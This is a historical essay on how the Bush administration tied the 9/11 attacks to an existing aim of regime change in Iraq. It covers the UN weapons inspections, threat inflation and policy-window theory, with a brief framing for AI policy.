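# From 9/11 to the Iraq War: how a shock was turned to an existing aim, how the weapons intelligence failed, and what this implies for an AI crisis

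## Iraq, weapons inspections and the aim of regime change, 1991–2001

On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist terrorist group based in Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, which had taken no part in the attacks. President George W. Bush's administration gave as its main justification Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which it feared Iraq might pass to terrorists. The invading forces found no stockpiles of these weapons. People who work on AI policy now cite the case because a serious accident or attack involving AI could similarly build support for measures that officials or companies already wanted, whether or not those measures addressed its cause.

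### The ceasefire of 1991

Iraq's weapons became an international issue after its ruler, Saddam Hussein, invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition of 42 states began air strikes on 17 January 1991 and had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait by the end of February, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the later war. The coalition did not go on to Baghdad. When Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rose against Saddam in March, his forces killed thousands of them, and by early April he was back in control.

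The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of peace. The Council adopted it on 3 April by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to give up, under international supervision, all its chemical and biological weapons, every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and the related plants and laboratories. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it named. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would carry out the nuclear inspections. Long-term monitoring would follow, to check that Iraq did not restart its weapons programmes.

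Paragraph 22 gave Iraq its reason to comply. Once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the disarmament terms, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end. This bargain with Saddam's government assumed that it would remain in power to meet the terms.

Washington hoped for more than that. Through the 1990s the United States and Britain followed a policy called containment. Joseph Stieb's *The Regime Change Consensus*, a history of how American opinion turned against containment, describes it as a mixture of sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones and occasional air strikes, meant to keep Iraq weak and disarmed and, if possible, to prepare Saddam's fall. Joyce Battle goes further in *The Iraq War* (2010), a National Security Archive collection of declassified papers with her commentary. She thinks the main American purpose of the sanctions was probably to provoke a coup. If she is right,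 the two sides never had the same understanding of the bargain.

### What the inspectors found, and how they came to leave

Iraq had real weapons programmes to dismantle. It had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the war of 1980–88 and against its own Kurdish citizens, most notoriously at Halabja in March 1988, where an estimated 5,000 people died. The United Nations chronology of the inspections largely records Iraqi declarations, each of which inspectors found to be incomplete. The first declaration, in April 1991, listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied that Iraq had a biological programme. In June Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. In September a team found a large store of papers on Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon. When the team refused to hand them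 back, Iraqi officials held it in a car park for four days.

In March 1992 Iraq admitted to another 89 missiles and to more chemical weapons. It said it had destroyed most of these in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present. This breached the resolution. It also made it much harder for Iraq to prove that the weapons no longer existed, because no independent observer had seen them destroyed, and the problem of accounting for them outlasted the inspections.

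The inspectors had nevertheless finished destroying large quantities of chemical agents and the equipment for making them by June 1994. On 1 July 1995, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but denied having put any agent into a weapon.

Five weeks later, on 8 August, General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of all Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. His departure prompted the government to withdraw its latest biological declaration and admit that it had filled weapons with biological agents after all. It then took the inspectors to a chicken farm where, it claimed, Kamel had hidden a mass of documents. Those papers led to further disclosures about the nerve agent VX and about work on a nuclear bomb.

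People have drawn opposite lessons from 1995. Some conclude that inspections were working, since UNSCOM had forced Iraq's central admission about biological weapons before Kamel defected. Others conclude that, because four years of inspections had missed a good deal that one defector brought to light, no Iraqi statement, and perhaps not even a clean inspection, could ever prove that Iraq had disarmed. Both views have some merit. American politicians mostly took the second, and it shaped how they interpreted every later gap in the record.

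Iraq continued to obstruct inspections in 1997 and 1998. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside one site filmed Iraqis burning documents and dumping the ash into a river. That autumn Iraq closed a class of "presidential sites" to them, and in February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad to negotiate entry. Inspectors completed a first visit to all eight sites by early April. Iraq suspended cooperation again on 5 August and stopped UNSCOM's work altogether on 31 October (ABC 17 News, *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*).

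UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain began several days of air strikes, Operation Desert Fox, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections, 1991-1998*. Saddam had made the inspectors' work impossible, but he did not expel them, although later accounts often say he did. Iraq had for some time accused the commission of spying for Washington. The accusation had some basis, since the United States admitted in January 1999 that UN inspectors had installed surveillance equipment used to spy on Saddam. UNSCOM never returned, and no successor inspected Iraq until late 2002.

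In October 1997 the IAEA reported that it saw no sign that Iraq still had the physical capacity to make usable amounts of nuclear bomb material. On Iraq's other weapons programmes, a UN panel of experts concluded in 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". According to the Arms Control Association, which quotes that finding, the panel also said that important questions remained open and that the risk of Iraq rebuilding would grow the longer inspectors stayed out. This is a fair summary of the position at the end of the decade. After that, outsiders knew less each year, and assessments relied increasingly on what Iraq had done in the past.

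### Regime change becomes official policy

Soon after the Gulf War, some people in Washington began campaigning for regime change in Iraq, meaning the removal of its government. They preferred to work through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that the CIA had funded, and its leader, Ahmad Chalabi. In 1993 Chalabi began promoting a plan in which revolts in the Shia south and the Kurdish north would bring the Iraqi army over to his side. Wayne Downing, a retired American general, developed a version that included former US special forces, air strikes and "liberated zones" free of sanctions. In April 1998 the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, had him present it to a closed meeting of senators from both parties.

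By then, advocates of regime change had made their case publicly in the Project for the New American Century's *Letter to President Clinton on Iraq* (1998). William Kristol and Robert Kagan had founded the Project in 1997 as a conservative foreign policy institute, according to the Clinton Library, which holds the letter as faxed to the White House on 26 January 1998. Its eighteen signatories told the president that containment was eroding and that his strategy should aim above all at removing Saddam from power. They said this meant being willing to use force in the near term, since diplomacy was failing. They believed that existing UN resolutions already gave the United States the authority to act.

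The signatories predicted that before long nobody would be able to tell with confidence "whether Iraq does or does not possess such weapons". They did not claim to know that Iraq had rebuilt its arsenal, but they treated the uncertainty itself as a danger. They argued that even a full return of the inspectors would not help much, because experience had shown how hard it was to monitor chemical and biological production. On this argument, no inspection result could count strongly in Iraq's favour, and only a change of government would remove the danger.

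At least nine of the eighteen signatories later held posts under George W. Bush. Donald Rumsfeld became defence secretary and Paul Wolfowitz his deputy. Others were Richard Armitage, John Bolton, Robert Zoellick, Elliott Abrams, Paula Dobriansky, Zalmay Khalilzad and Peter Rodman, while Richard Perle advised Rumsfeld from outside. The list is weaker evidence than people sometimes claim, because Dick Cheney, the future vice president and a leading advocate of the war, did not sign. Armitage, who did sign, became deputy to Colin Powell, the most cautious member of the Bush cabinet on Iraq.

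The group wrote again on 29 May, to the leaders of Congress, in its *Letter to Gingrich and Lott on Iraq* (1998), complaining that the president had not changed course. In October Congress passed the *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998*. Under its third section, American policy should be "to support efforts to remove the regime headed by Saddam Hussein" and to promote a democratic government in its place. According to the US Congress record of the bill, the House passed it by 360 votes to 38 on 5 October, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent two days later.

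The Act provided only modest means for regime change. It allowed the president to give opposition groups up to $97 million worth of equipment, services and training from the Pentagon's stocks, and authorised $2 million for broadcasting. Under Section 8, nothing in the Act apart from that military aid could be read as authority for using American forces. Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998*, welcomed the prospect of new leadership in Baghdad but called the new powers discretionary. He mentioned $8 million already available to help the opposition unify, and said sanctions and the Security Council's disarmament effort would continue.

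From 31 October 1998, when Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, the United States had two policies on Iraq that were hard to reconcile. The UN resolution allowed Saddam to end the sanctions by disarming, but the aim under American law was to remove him whether he disarmed or not, so he could reasonably wonder what he would gain by disarming. The Act was not to blame for the end of the inspections. Iraq stopped UNSCOM's work on the day Clinton signed it, but had already suspended cooperation in August, before anyone had introduced the bill.

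### The new administration, January to August 2001

Three days after Bush's inauguration, Powell, the new secretary of state, received a memo from his department that traced the regime change policy to the 1998 Act. The memo quoted Clinton in support of several of its ideas, though not of an invasion.

According to Battle's commentary, the heads of the national security agencies first met at the end of January. Iraq's effect on the region was on the agenda, and Bush asked the Pentagon to look into military options and the CIA to improve its intelligence. On 1 February Wolfowitz pressed for arming the opposition. In April the agencies' deputy heads met to discuss terrorism, and Richard Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism chief, tried to talk about Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. By Clarke's account, Wolfowitz tried to move the conversation to Iraq.

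The proposals became more specific in the summer. On 13 July Wolfowitz argued for recognising a provisional government and setting up an enclave in southern Iraq, which together with the Kurdish north would be called "Free Iraq". It would receive the Iraqi assets that Washington had frozen and expand to take in the oilfields. Powell thought the scheme ludicrous. Rumsfeld wanted the president's opinion, and on 27 July he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asking for high-level meetings. He told her that sanctions were failing and that Iraq's air defences, which threatened the American aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones, seemed to be improving. He set out a range of options and remarked that the United States would be in a much better position in the region and beyond if Saddam were gone.

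On 1 August the deputies sent their superiors a top secret paper called "A Liberation Strategy", the name of Downing's old plan. It discussed support for the opposition and possible direct American military action. Powell warned Bush that the strategy would be harder than its backers claimed. Bush called it "good contingency planning". At about the same time, the new head of the CIA's Iraq operations group was concluding that a coup would fail and that only a full-scale invasion could remove Saddam. Rumsfeld also remained interested in Iraq. The source notes in The Rumsfeld Papers' *Out of the Box* include a memo of his headed "Iraq" and dated 10 September 2001.

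The Iraq Inquiry found that, before the 9/11 attacks, the British government was instead working on narrower sanctions, limited to prohibited goods, to win back international support for containment.

### How firm was the aim?

Historians disagree about what this activity amounted to. The best-known charge came from Paul O'Neill, Bush's first treasury secretary, who attended the early meetings and gave his recollections to the journalist Ron Suskind for *The Price of Loyalty* (2004). *O'Neill's Claims Against Bush Supported By 1998 'War' Letters to Clinton*, an article Scoop published the month the book came out, describes his charge as one of secret planning for war eight months before the attacks. Battle similarly argues that regime change was on Bush's agenda when he took office and that his administration was well along the path to war before September. She concludes that the attacks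 were a distraction from the invasion of Iraq, not the motive for it.

Her documents do not quite support that conclusion. They show that senior people wanted Saddam gone and spent a great deal of time on the matter. But for the meetings she relies mostly on memoirs and journalists' interviews, including O'Neill's, and the pre-September papers she reproduces contain no decision to invade. Wolfowitz's own proposal that July was for an enclave and an exile army. The 1998 letters, which Scoop's article offers as support for O'Neill, show what Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz wanted while they were out of office, but they are rather poor evidence of a plan.

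The main scholarly case on the other side is Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), for which he interviewed many of the officials involved. According to the CIA journal's *Review Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), Leffler finds that the administration had no plan to attack Iraq before 11 September or immediately after it, and he stresses how much Bush's policy continued Clinton's. In his account of the months before the attacks, as summarised in a second review on the history site Bunk, officials thought the Iraqi problem was getting worse but showed little urgency about it.

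Leffler's critics question his sources. In Costigliola, Casler and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-6*, a scholarly discussion of the book, Richard Immerman complains that much of it "approximates the history that policymakers want to be written". James Lebovic thinks that Leffler understates some officials' early determination to invade. Leffler answers that he checked the interviews against documents from the time, and that his portrait of Bush's team as too fearful and hubristic is unlikely to please them. The complaint about self-serving memory is fair, and it also applies to O'Neill, since Bush had dismissed him.

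Much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes between the aim, the plans and the decision to invade. By September 2001, removing Saddam was a firm aim and had been official policy for nearly three years. There were conflicting plans for doing so, mostly built around Iraqi exiles. There is no good evidence that a decision to invade had been made before then, and Bush's remark in August suggests that he did not think he had made one.

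Stieb asks instead why so few people outside the administration later stood in the way of an invasion. Neoconservatives, who wanted to use American military supremacy to spread democracy, led the campaign against containment. But in his account they drew support from Democrats as well as Republicans, from liberal intellectuals, and from left-wing and religious opponents of the sanctions. These people all believed that Saddam's regime was totalitarian and could not be managed, and that sanctions and inspections would eventually collapse. Few of them called for an invasion before September 2001, but they had stopped defending containment.

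This helps to explain how the doubters of 2002 behaved. Powell and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, argued with Bush about how to proceed and won more time for diplomacy and inspections. But they did not dispute the goal, and when Bush declared that diplomacy had failed, they had no alternative to propose. Containment still had defenders, among them Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer, but they were isolated. Stieb still holds the hawks responsible. He points out that Congress, the public and the allies did not suddenly demand war with Iraq after the attacks, and that the first push came from Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld and others who had long wanted Saddam gone.

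### Policy windows and threat inflation

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how a wish of this kind becomes policy. Officials worry about a changing list of problems. Specialists and campaigners work on solutions they favour, often for years and often with no particular problem in view. The political mood shifts independently, because of an election or a disaster, for example. Usually these three do not line up, and little happens. When they do, typically after some event, a short "policy window" opens in which stalled measures can pass. Kingdon's example is urban mass transit, which its advocates offered first as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortages of the 1970s.

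The proposed solution, buses and trains, stayed the same while the problem it was meant to solve changed. People who already have a proposal drafted have a large advantage when a policy window opens, because nobody has time to draft another. An existing agenda is a measure that its backers wanted before an event and then use the event to justify. Such an agenda can be legitimate. Someone who had argued for stronger cockpit doors before September 2001 was right to argue for them again that October, since weak doors had helped the hijackers succeed. Redirection is the narrower case in which people use a shock to justify an existing agenda that would do little about the shock's cause. Removing Saddam was redirection if, as the later inquiries found, he had no part in the attacks and no working partnership with al-Qaeda.

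To connect such a measure to the shock, its backers usually need a danger common to both, and they tend to turn to threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. In his memo of July 2001, Rumsfeld predicted that within a few years the United States would "undoubtedly have to confront a Saddam armed with nuclear weapons". He was writing privately to a colleague and very likely believed it, so threat inflation does not require a lie or an audience. The worry was not foolish, given what inspectors had uncovered in 1991 and 1995, but the evidence did not justify the word "undoubtedly". The IAEA's last full report had found no remaining capacity to make bomb material, and the inspectors had been away for more than two years. Rumsfeld could have written that the United States no longer knew what Iraq was doing and that the risk was growing,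 which would have been accurate and still alarming.

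## How Iraq became part of the response to 9/11, September 2001 to July 2002

### Rumsfeld's orders and Bush's question

Rumsfeld raised Iraq within hours of the attacks. His aide Stephen Cambone took notes as he gave orders from the military command centre in the Pentagon, which one of the hijacked airliners had hit that morning. CBS News' *Plans For Iraq Attack Began On 9/11* (2002) first made the notes public. Around noon George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Rumsfeld about an intercepted telephone call in which one of bin Laden's operatives spoke of having heard good news. Rumsfeld thought this too vague to act on. Then the CIA reported that three of the hijackers were suspected members of al-Qaeda. At 2.40 p.m. Rumsfeld asked for the "best info fast" and whether it was good enough to hit Saddam Hussein "at same time", not only bin Laden. Cambone's notes continue, "Go massive. Sweep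 it all up. Things related and not."

A blogger, Thad Anderson, later obtained the handwritten pages under the freedom of information law, and Clemons's *More Evidence that Iraq War Plan Started on 9/11* quotes another line from them, "Hard to get a good case". Rumsfeld wanted someone to judge whether the information was good enough, so at that moment he was treating an attack on Saddam as something that needed evidence. People often quote the notes to prove that he did not care who was responsible, and "Things related and not" does read that way. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime*, a chapter of the official 2004 report on the attacks, he later explained that he had been considering Saddam, bin Laden or perhaps somebody else as the culprit. It is harder to explain why he sent a Pentagon lawyer to get "support" for a link between Iraq and bin Laden from Wolfowitz, the official most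 convinced that there was one.

That evening, when Bush met his closest advisers, Rumsfeld urged them to think broadly about who might have harboured the attackers, and named Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Iran. The next day, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, Rumsfeld asked whether the attacks offered an "opportunity" to target Iraq. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Memo of Rumsfeld’s Post-9/11 Middle East Visit Highlights Logistical Challenges* cites Woodward's account.

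Bush had suspicions of his own. Richard Clarke said that on the evening of 12 September the president told him and some of his staff to find out whether Saddam was involved "in any way". Clarke said he answered that al-Qaeda had done it and that earlier searches had found no real links with Iraq. He later described Bush's manner as intimidating. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that Clarke had mischaracterised the exchange, but accepted that he might well have asked about Iraq. According to the Commission's *Notes* to the chapter, Clarke's deputy remembered the conversation but not the intimidation. The question was reasonable in any case, because Iraq had been an enemy for eleven years and American pilots were still in combat there.

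Clarke's office replied on 18 September that it had found some anecdotal evidence connecting Iraq with al-Qaeda, but no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks. Zalmay Khalilzad, who handled Afghanistan for Rice, agreed. He had signed the 1998 letter calling for Saddam's removal, so reluctance to confront Iraq is unlikely to explain his agreement. On 21 September the CIA told Bush in his daily brief that it had no evidence that Iraq was involved in the attacks.

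### Camp David

By then Bush had settled what to do first. Over the weekend of 15 and 16 September he met his advisers at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. In a briefing paper, the Defense Department proposed three priority targets: al-Qaeda, Iraq and the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden. It classed al-Qaeda and Iraq as strategic threats. It included Iraq because of the country's long involvement in terrorism and its interest in WMD, reasons that did not depend on Iraq having played a part in the attacks.

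Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, had set out the aim of each campaign in a memo to Rumsfeld on 14 September, parts of which stayed secret until August 2024. Feith (2001) wrote in *Strategic Planning Guidance for the Joint Staff* that the campaign in Afghanistan would aim to "alter the behavior of the Taliban regime" and defeat al-Qaeda. American forces would try to cripple the Taliban's ability to govern only if the Taliban refused to help. In Iraq the purpose was "to eliminate a regime that engages in and supports terrorism" and that threatened vital American interests. Feith thought this might take ground troops, who could also seize the southern oilfields, which produced 60 percent of Iraq's oil. His plan gave the Taliban a chance to stay in power even though they had sheltered the attackers, but gave no such chance to Iraq's government, which was not known to have sheltered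 them.

At Camp David, Wolfowitz argued for striking Iraq in "this round" of the war on terrorism. Powell recalled that Wolfowitz could not justify his belief that Iraq was behind the attacks. In Powell's view, Wolfowitz was "using this event as a way to deal with the Iraq problem". Powell warned that attacking Iraq could destroy the international coalition then forming against the Taliban.

The Iraq Inquiry, in *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002*, uses the memoirs of Bush and Tenet to describe the views of Bush's advisers. Rumsfeld said that dealing with Iraq would show a major commitment to fighting terrorism. Cheney thought that Saddam was a threat they would have to address, but that "now is not a good time to do it". In an informal vote on including Iraq in the immediate response, four advisers were against, none was in favour, and Rumsfeld abstained.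 By his own account, Bush decided on 16 September to seek a diplomatic solution in Iraq unless he received definitive evidence tying Saddam to the plot.

Bush's conduct that month is the best evidence against the view that he seized on the attacks to invade Iraq. General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told the Commission that Bush had refused his requests to do more planning for military action in Iraq, once before the attacks and again shortly afterwards. On 20 September Bush told Tony Blair that Iraq was not the immediate problem. He said that some of his officials disagreed, but that the decision was his.

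He had only postponed the question, though. On 17 September he ordered the Pentagon to be ready in case Iraq acted against American interests, with plans that might include occupying Iraqi oilfields. Joyce Battle, citing Feith's memoir in an essay for the National Security Archive, writes that Bush asked for war plans and a cost estimate as early as 13 September, which is hard to reconcile with what Franks remembered.

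Over the next few months officials tied Iraq to the attacks with four arguments, which they often mixed together. One was that Saddam had helped the hijackers. Another was that even a small chance that he had helped them was too dangerous to ignore. Some officials wanted to topple him as a warning to other hostile governments, and many feared that he would supply terrorists with weapons in future. These arguments had different premises, so evidence that refuted one could leave another unaffected.

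### Complicity, and a 10 percent chance of it

The argument from complicity was that Iraq had taken part in the attacks, and that a government that had done so had to go. Few Americans would have disputed the second premise. Wolfowitz gave his reasons for believing the first in a memo to Rumsfeld on 17 September, headed "Preventing More Events". He cited Saddam's praise for the attacks, his record of involvement in terrorism, and a theory that Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, was an Iraqi agent.

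This evidence was weak. Saddam's pleasure at the attacks was no evidence that he knew of them beforehand. Wolfowitz had tried in June to get the CIA to explore the Yousef theory, and the Commission later found no credible evidence for any Iraqi role in the 1993 bombing. By 21 September Clarke's staff and the CIA had both looked for Iraqi involvement in the new attacks and found none. Iraqi complicity was still possible after only ten days of investigation, but that possibility was not enough to justify a war.

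Wolfowitz answered this in the same memo. If there was even a 10 percent chance that Saddam was behind the attacks, he wrote, the government should give maximum priority to eliminating that threat. He thought the odds were "far more" than 10 percent. The form of the argument is reasonable, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

Whether a 10 percent suspicion justifies an action depends on how much would be lost by acting. If a war would certainly remove a threat that exists with probability *p* and would do harm *H*, the expected harm it prevents is at most *p* × *H*. At 10 percent, the war is worth fighting only if it causes losses of less than a tenth of *H*, and those losses are close to certain. The same money, troops and attention could also have been used against al-Qaeda, whose guilt was not in doubt and whose leaders were still free. A 10 percent suspicion was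 a good reason to investigate, which took few resources. If investigators kept finding nothing, the estimate should have fallen below 10 percent.

Wolfowitz argued the other way. In a second memo, on 18 September, he wondered why officials had given so little thought to suicide pilots, and blamed a "failure of imagination" and a habit of dismissing possibilities. This was a fair criticism of the government's record before the attacks. But applied to Iraq, it made the lack of evidence almost irrelevant, because any official who reported finding nothing could be accused of lacking imagination. The reasoning also had no obvious limit, since Bush had wondered about Iran too, and someone could have assigned a small probability of involvement to several other states.

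### Iraq as an example to others

Rumsfeld's reasons had less to do with whether Iraq was guilty. According to Battle, he said on 12 September that Iraq had better targets than Afghanistan, and a day later that an attack on Iraq would make governments that supported terrorists think twice. His department was unhappy with the targets in Afghanistan. In *Briefing President on Operational Plan*, a draft of talking points for Rumsfeld dated 20 September, Feith (2001) warned that Bush would find Franks's plan disappointing. The plan provided for a few days of bombing in a country with "nothing of high value", and its main target was a fertiliser factory that might have had no military use. Feith feared that a weak start could undermine the whole effort. A memo of the same date, apparently also by Feith and perhaps never sent, suggested deliberately choosing a target unconnected with al-Qaeda,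 such as Iraq.

On 30 September Rumsfeld told Bush that the war would fail unless it significantly changed the world's political map. His memo, published by the National Security Archive, proposed as a goal "New regimes in Afghanistan and another key State (or two) that supports terrorism". Common Dreams' *Pentagon Targeted Iran for Regime Change after 9/11* (2008) describes a related Pentagon campaign plan that listed the Taliban and Saddam's government as possible targets. Censors had blacked out the names of four other states.

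This argument assumed that hostile governments backed terrorists because they expected to get away with it, that seeing one such government overthrown would change that expectation, and that Afghanistan was too poor and weak to serve as the example. It did not depend on Iraq having had any role in the 11 September attacks. It is the clearest case of redirection among the arguments, because any sufficiently hostile government within reach would have served the purpose.

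There was already some evidence of how governments were reacting. On 13 September Richard Armitage, Powell's deputy, gave Pakistan, which had influence over the Taliban, seven demands. They included landing rights for American aircraft and an end to fuel shipments to the Taliban. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, accepted all seven that day. Because Pakistan had worked with Washington before, it is a poor guide to how Iran or Libya would behave, but the threat alone had been enough to make it comply. Afghanistan was also a better example than Feith had expected. The Taliban fled Kabul in mid-November and had lost every major city by early December.

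An attack on Iraq might even have weakened deterrence, because a threat deters governments only if they believe that their conduct determines whether they are punished. If the United States overthrew a government that had taken no part in 9/11, others could conclude that good behaviour would not protect them.

### The anthrax letters and the fear of a supplier

A week after the attacks, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and then to two senators. Five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, but in the autumn of 2001 nobody knew where the spores had come from.

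*Bush, 9/11, and the Roots of the Iraq War* (2023), Leffler's article about the notes of Bush's interview with the 9/11 Commission, describes real fear inside the White House. The National Archives released the notes in November 2022. The Secret Service limited the time Bush and Cheney spent together, and the Speaker of the House, next in line after Cheney, left Washington for a while. Bush went through the latest threats with the CIA every day. In Leffler's reading, Bush was haunted by his failure to prevent the first attack. He believed that preventing another was his most basic duty, and he knew that his opponents would blame him if he missed one. The notes make it hard to believe the alarm was an act, but they don't show whether Iraq was the right thing to fear.

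In this atmosphere the argument about a future supplier gained support. The argument was roughly that Iraq had WMD or soon would, that Saddam might give some to terrorists, that the United States could not count on detecting or deterring the handover, and that overthrowing him would do more to prevent it than inspections or other measures could.

Most Western governments accepted some version of the first claim. In December 2001 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that the British, French and German governments all regarded Iraq's weapons capabilities as a threat. But it also indicated that they relied on intelligence shared by the United States, so their agreement was not much of an independent check. Rumsfeld himself had said on television in February 2001 that Iraq was "probably not a nuclear threat at the present time".

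There was much less evidence for the claim that Saddam might give weapons to terrorists. Clarke's office had found no confirmed reports of Saddam cooperating with bin Laden on unconventional weapons, and noted that bin Laden resented his secular rule. According to Leffler, Bush ignored the judgment of some analysts that Saddam would not pass weapons to terrorists even if he had them. Their view is plausible, because Saddam would have been giving people he did not control the means to provoke an American invasion. He had been reckless before, for example in Kuwait, so there was some risk. But the Americans who feared a handover were relying mainly on his character and his past.

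Officials could still argue that Saddam might supply terrorists with weapons after the claim that he was complicit in 9/11 had failed, because the supplier argument was about the future. Investigators could look for payments, meetings and travel records connecting Iraq with the hijackers and report that they had found none that held up, but they could not show that Saddam would never arm a terrorist. The attacks had also strengthened one step in the argument, because they left little doubt that al-Qaeda would use a terrible weapon if it got one. The anthrax letters showed how little material it took to cause panic. Both events made the whole scenario feel more likely, though neither revealed anything about what Saddam was willing to do. An official who had suspected him of complicity could give up the suspicion and keep the conclusion, much as Kingdon's transit planners kept proposing buses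 and trains when the problem changed.

The reasoning behind Wolfowitz's 10 percent also applied to Iraq's weapons. If a small chance of a nuclear or biological attack was intolerable, not knowing what Iraq had became a reason to act. A commentary in War on the Rocks endorses political scientist Robert Farley's view that uncertainty about the weapons helped the administration, whose officials based their case on what Iraq might be able to do and might intend.

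### The war plan of November 2001

Rumsfeld had turned his attention back to Iraq well before the Taliban fell. On 29 September he asked the military chiefs to prepare options for finding WMD and changing the regime. On 21 November Bush told him to update the Iraq war plan and keep the work secret. By Woodward's account, Bush wanted to know what it would take to "protect America" by removing Saddam. The existing plan called for about 500,000 troops and a build-up of some seven months. Rumsfeld thought it was too large and too slow.

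On 27 November Rumsfeld flew to Florida to see Franks alone, with talking points he had drafted with Wolfowitz and Feith. Much of the content came from plans that Ahmad Chalabi and Wayne Downing had promoted in the 1990s, including a provisional government funded by oil revenue. The notes also listed events that might start a war: a move by Saddam against the Kurds, the discovery of an Iraqi connection with the 9/11 attacks or the anthrax letters, or a dispute over weapons inspections. One line read "Start now thinking about inspection demands." The last proposal was an "influence campaign", with no start date.

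The notes opened with the words "Focus on WMD". The National Security Archive takes this as confirmation that officials were already looking for ways to justify an invasion. Feith explains it differently in a passage of his memoir reproduced by 911plus. He writes that Rumsfeld believed the main danger in the wider war was an extremist group with a biological or nuclear weapon. Rumsfeld thought Iraq might supply such a weapon, so the campaign should do everything possible to prevent that.

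Feith has an interest in this version, but it has some support. Rumsfeld had named finding WMD as a military objective two months earlier, in an internal request to his commanders that he had no need to tailor to the public. The list of possible triggers fits Feith's account less well. Military planners routinely consider how a war might begin, but if fear of a handover had been the whole motive, it is odd that an attack on the Kurds would have served equally well as an occasion for war. The aim of removing Saddam was fixed, while the notes left open what would trigger the war. Rumsfeld knew that the public would want a reason. In another memo from this period, published by The Intercept (2018), he remarked that the administration would probably have to "make our case" for anything it did after Afghanistan.

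The recollections of Bush's aides suggest that when he ordered an Iraq war plan in November 2001, he did not yet know whether he would invade, and that he hoped the threat of force would make Saddam readmit inspectors and give up his weapons. Bush told the Commission that the lack of a ready plan for Afghanistan had hampered him before 9/11, and Leffler connects the November order with his determination not to be without a plan again.

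### From the "axis of evil" to Downing Street

On 29 January 2002, in his State of the Union address, Bush grouped Iraq with Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" and warned that such governments could provide weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. This was the public version of the supplier argument. Nobody had established that any of the three took part in the 9/11 attacks. State Department analysts had said in December that France and Germany would find an attack on Iraq highly problematic without "incontrovertible evidence" of Iraqi links to 9/11. The US government did not have such evidence. The analysts thought only Blair was likely to support an attack, and that doing so would cause him substantial political damage.

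Wolfowitz explained in May 2003 how weapons had become the main public reason for war. *Vanity Fair* quoted him as saying that the administration had settled on WMD "for bureaucratic reasons", because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. Many readers took this as a confession that the weapons were a pretext. The Washington Examiner's *What Wolfowitz Really Said* defended him against the magazine's account, and the Pentagon published its own transcript of the interview. In the transcript, which CNN (2003) read on air, he went on to name WMD, support for terrorism, and Saddam's criminal treatment of Iraqis as three fundamental concerns.

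Wolfowitz said more when a reporter called to ask what he had meant, as recorded in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Interview with Karen DeYoung, Washington Post* (2003). He said the connection between terrorism and WMD had worried Bush from the beginning, and he thought that connection was the "axis" in the "axis of evil". But he said the intelligence agencies had argued back and forth about Iraq's part in terrorism, while they had hardly disagreed about its weapons. He denied overselling the threat, citing the 3,000 dead on September 11 and what someone had done with envelopes of anthrax.

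In his full remarks, he was describing how officials with several motives picked the one that would cause the least argument among them, not admitting to a lie. The supplier argument needed Saddam both to have weapons and to be willing to give them away. Unfortunately, as a result of that choice, the public case emphasized the weapons, which nobody was disputing, rather than his willingness to share them. Agreement within the government made the claim about weapons easy to use, whether or not it was true.

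By the summer of 2002 the British government believed that war was coming. On 23 July Blair met his senior ministers and officials, and his aide Matthew Rycroft wrote the minutes, which leaked in 2005 and became known as the Downing Street memo. PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005) gives them in full. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just been in Washington and reported that people there now saw military action as inevitable, and that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force, "justified by the conjunction of terrorism and WMD". The memo became famous for its next sentence, "But the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy."

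The journalist Mark Danner (2005) concluded in *The Secret Way to War* that Bush had made his decision by then and that only the justification remained to be worked out. The minutes give this good support, since the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, also thought it clear that Bush had made up his mind, even if the timing was still open. But the memo's account of American thinking is Rycroft's summary of Dearlove's impression of conversations with unnamed Americans, and at the same meeting the defence secretary said that Washington had taken no decisions. The memo is therefore strong evidence of what America's closest ally expected, but weaker evidence of what Bush had decided. "Fixed" also need not mean that anyone was inventing intelligence, since officials could arrange evidence to suit a policy while believing all of it.

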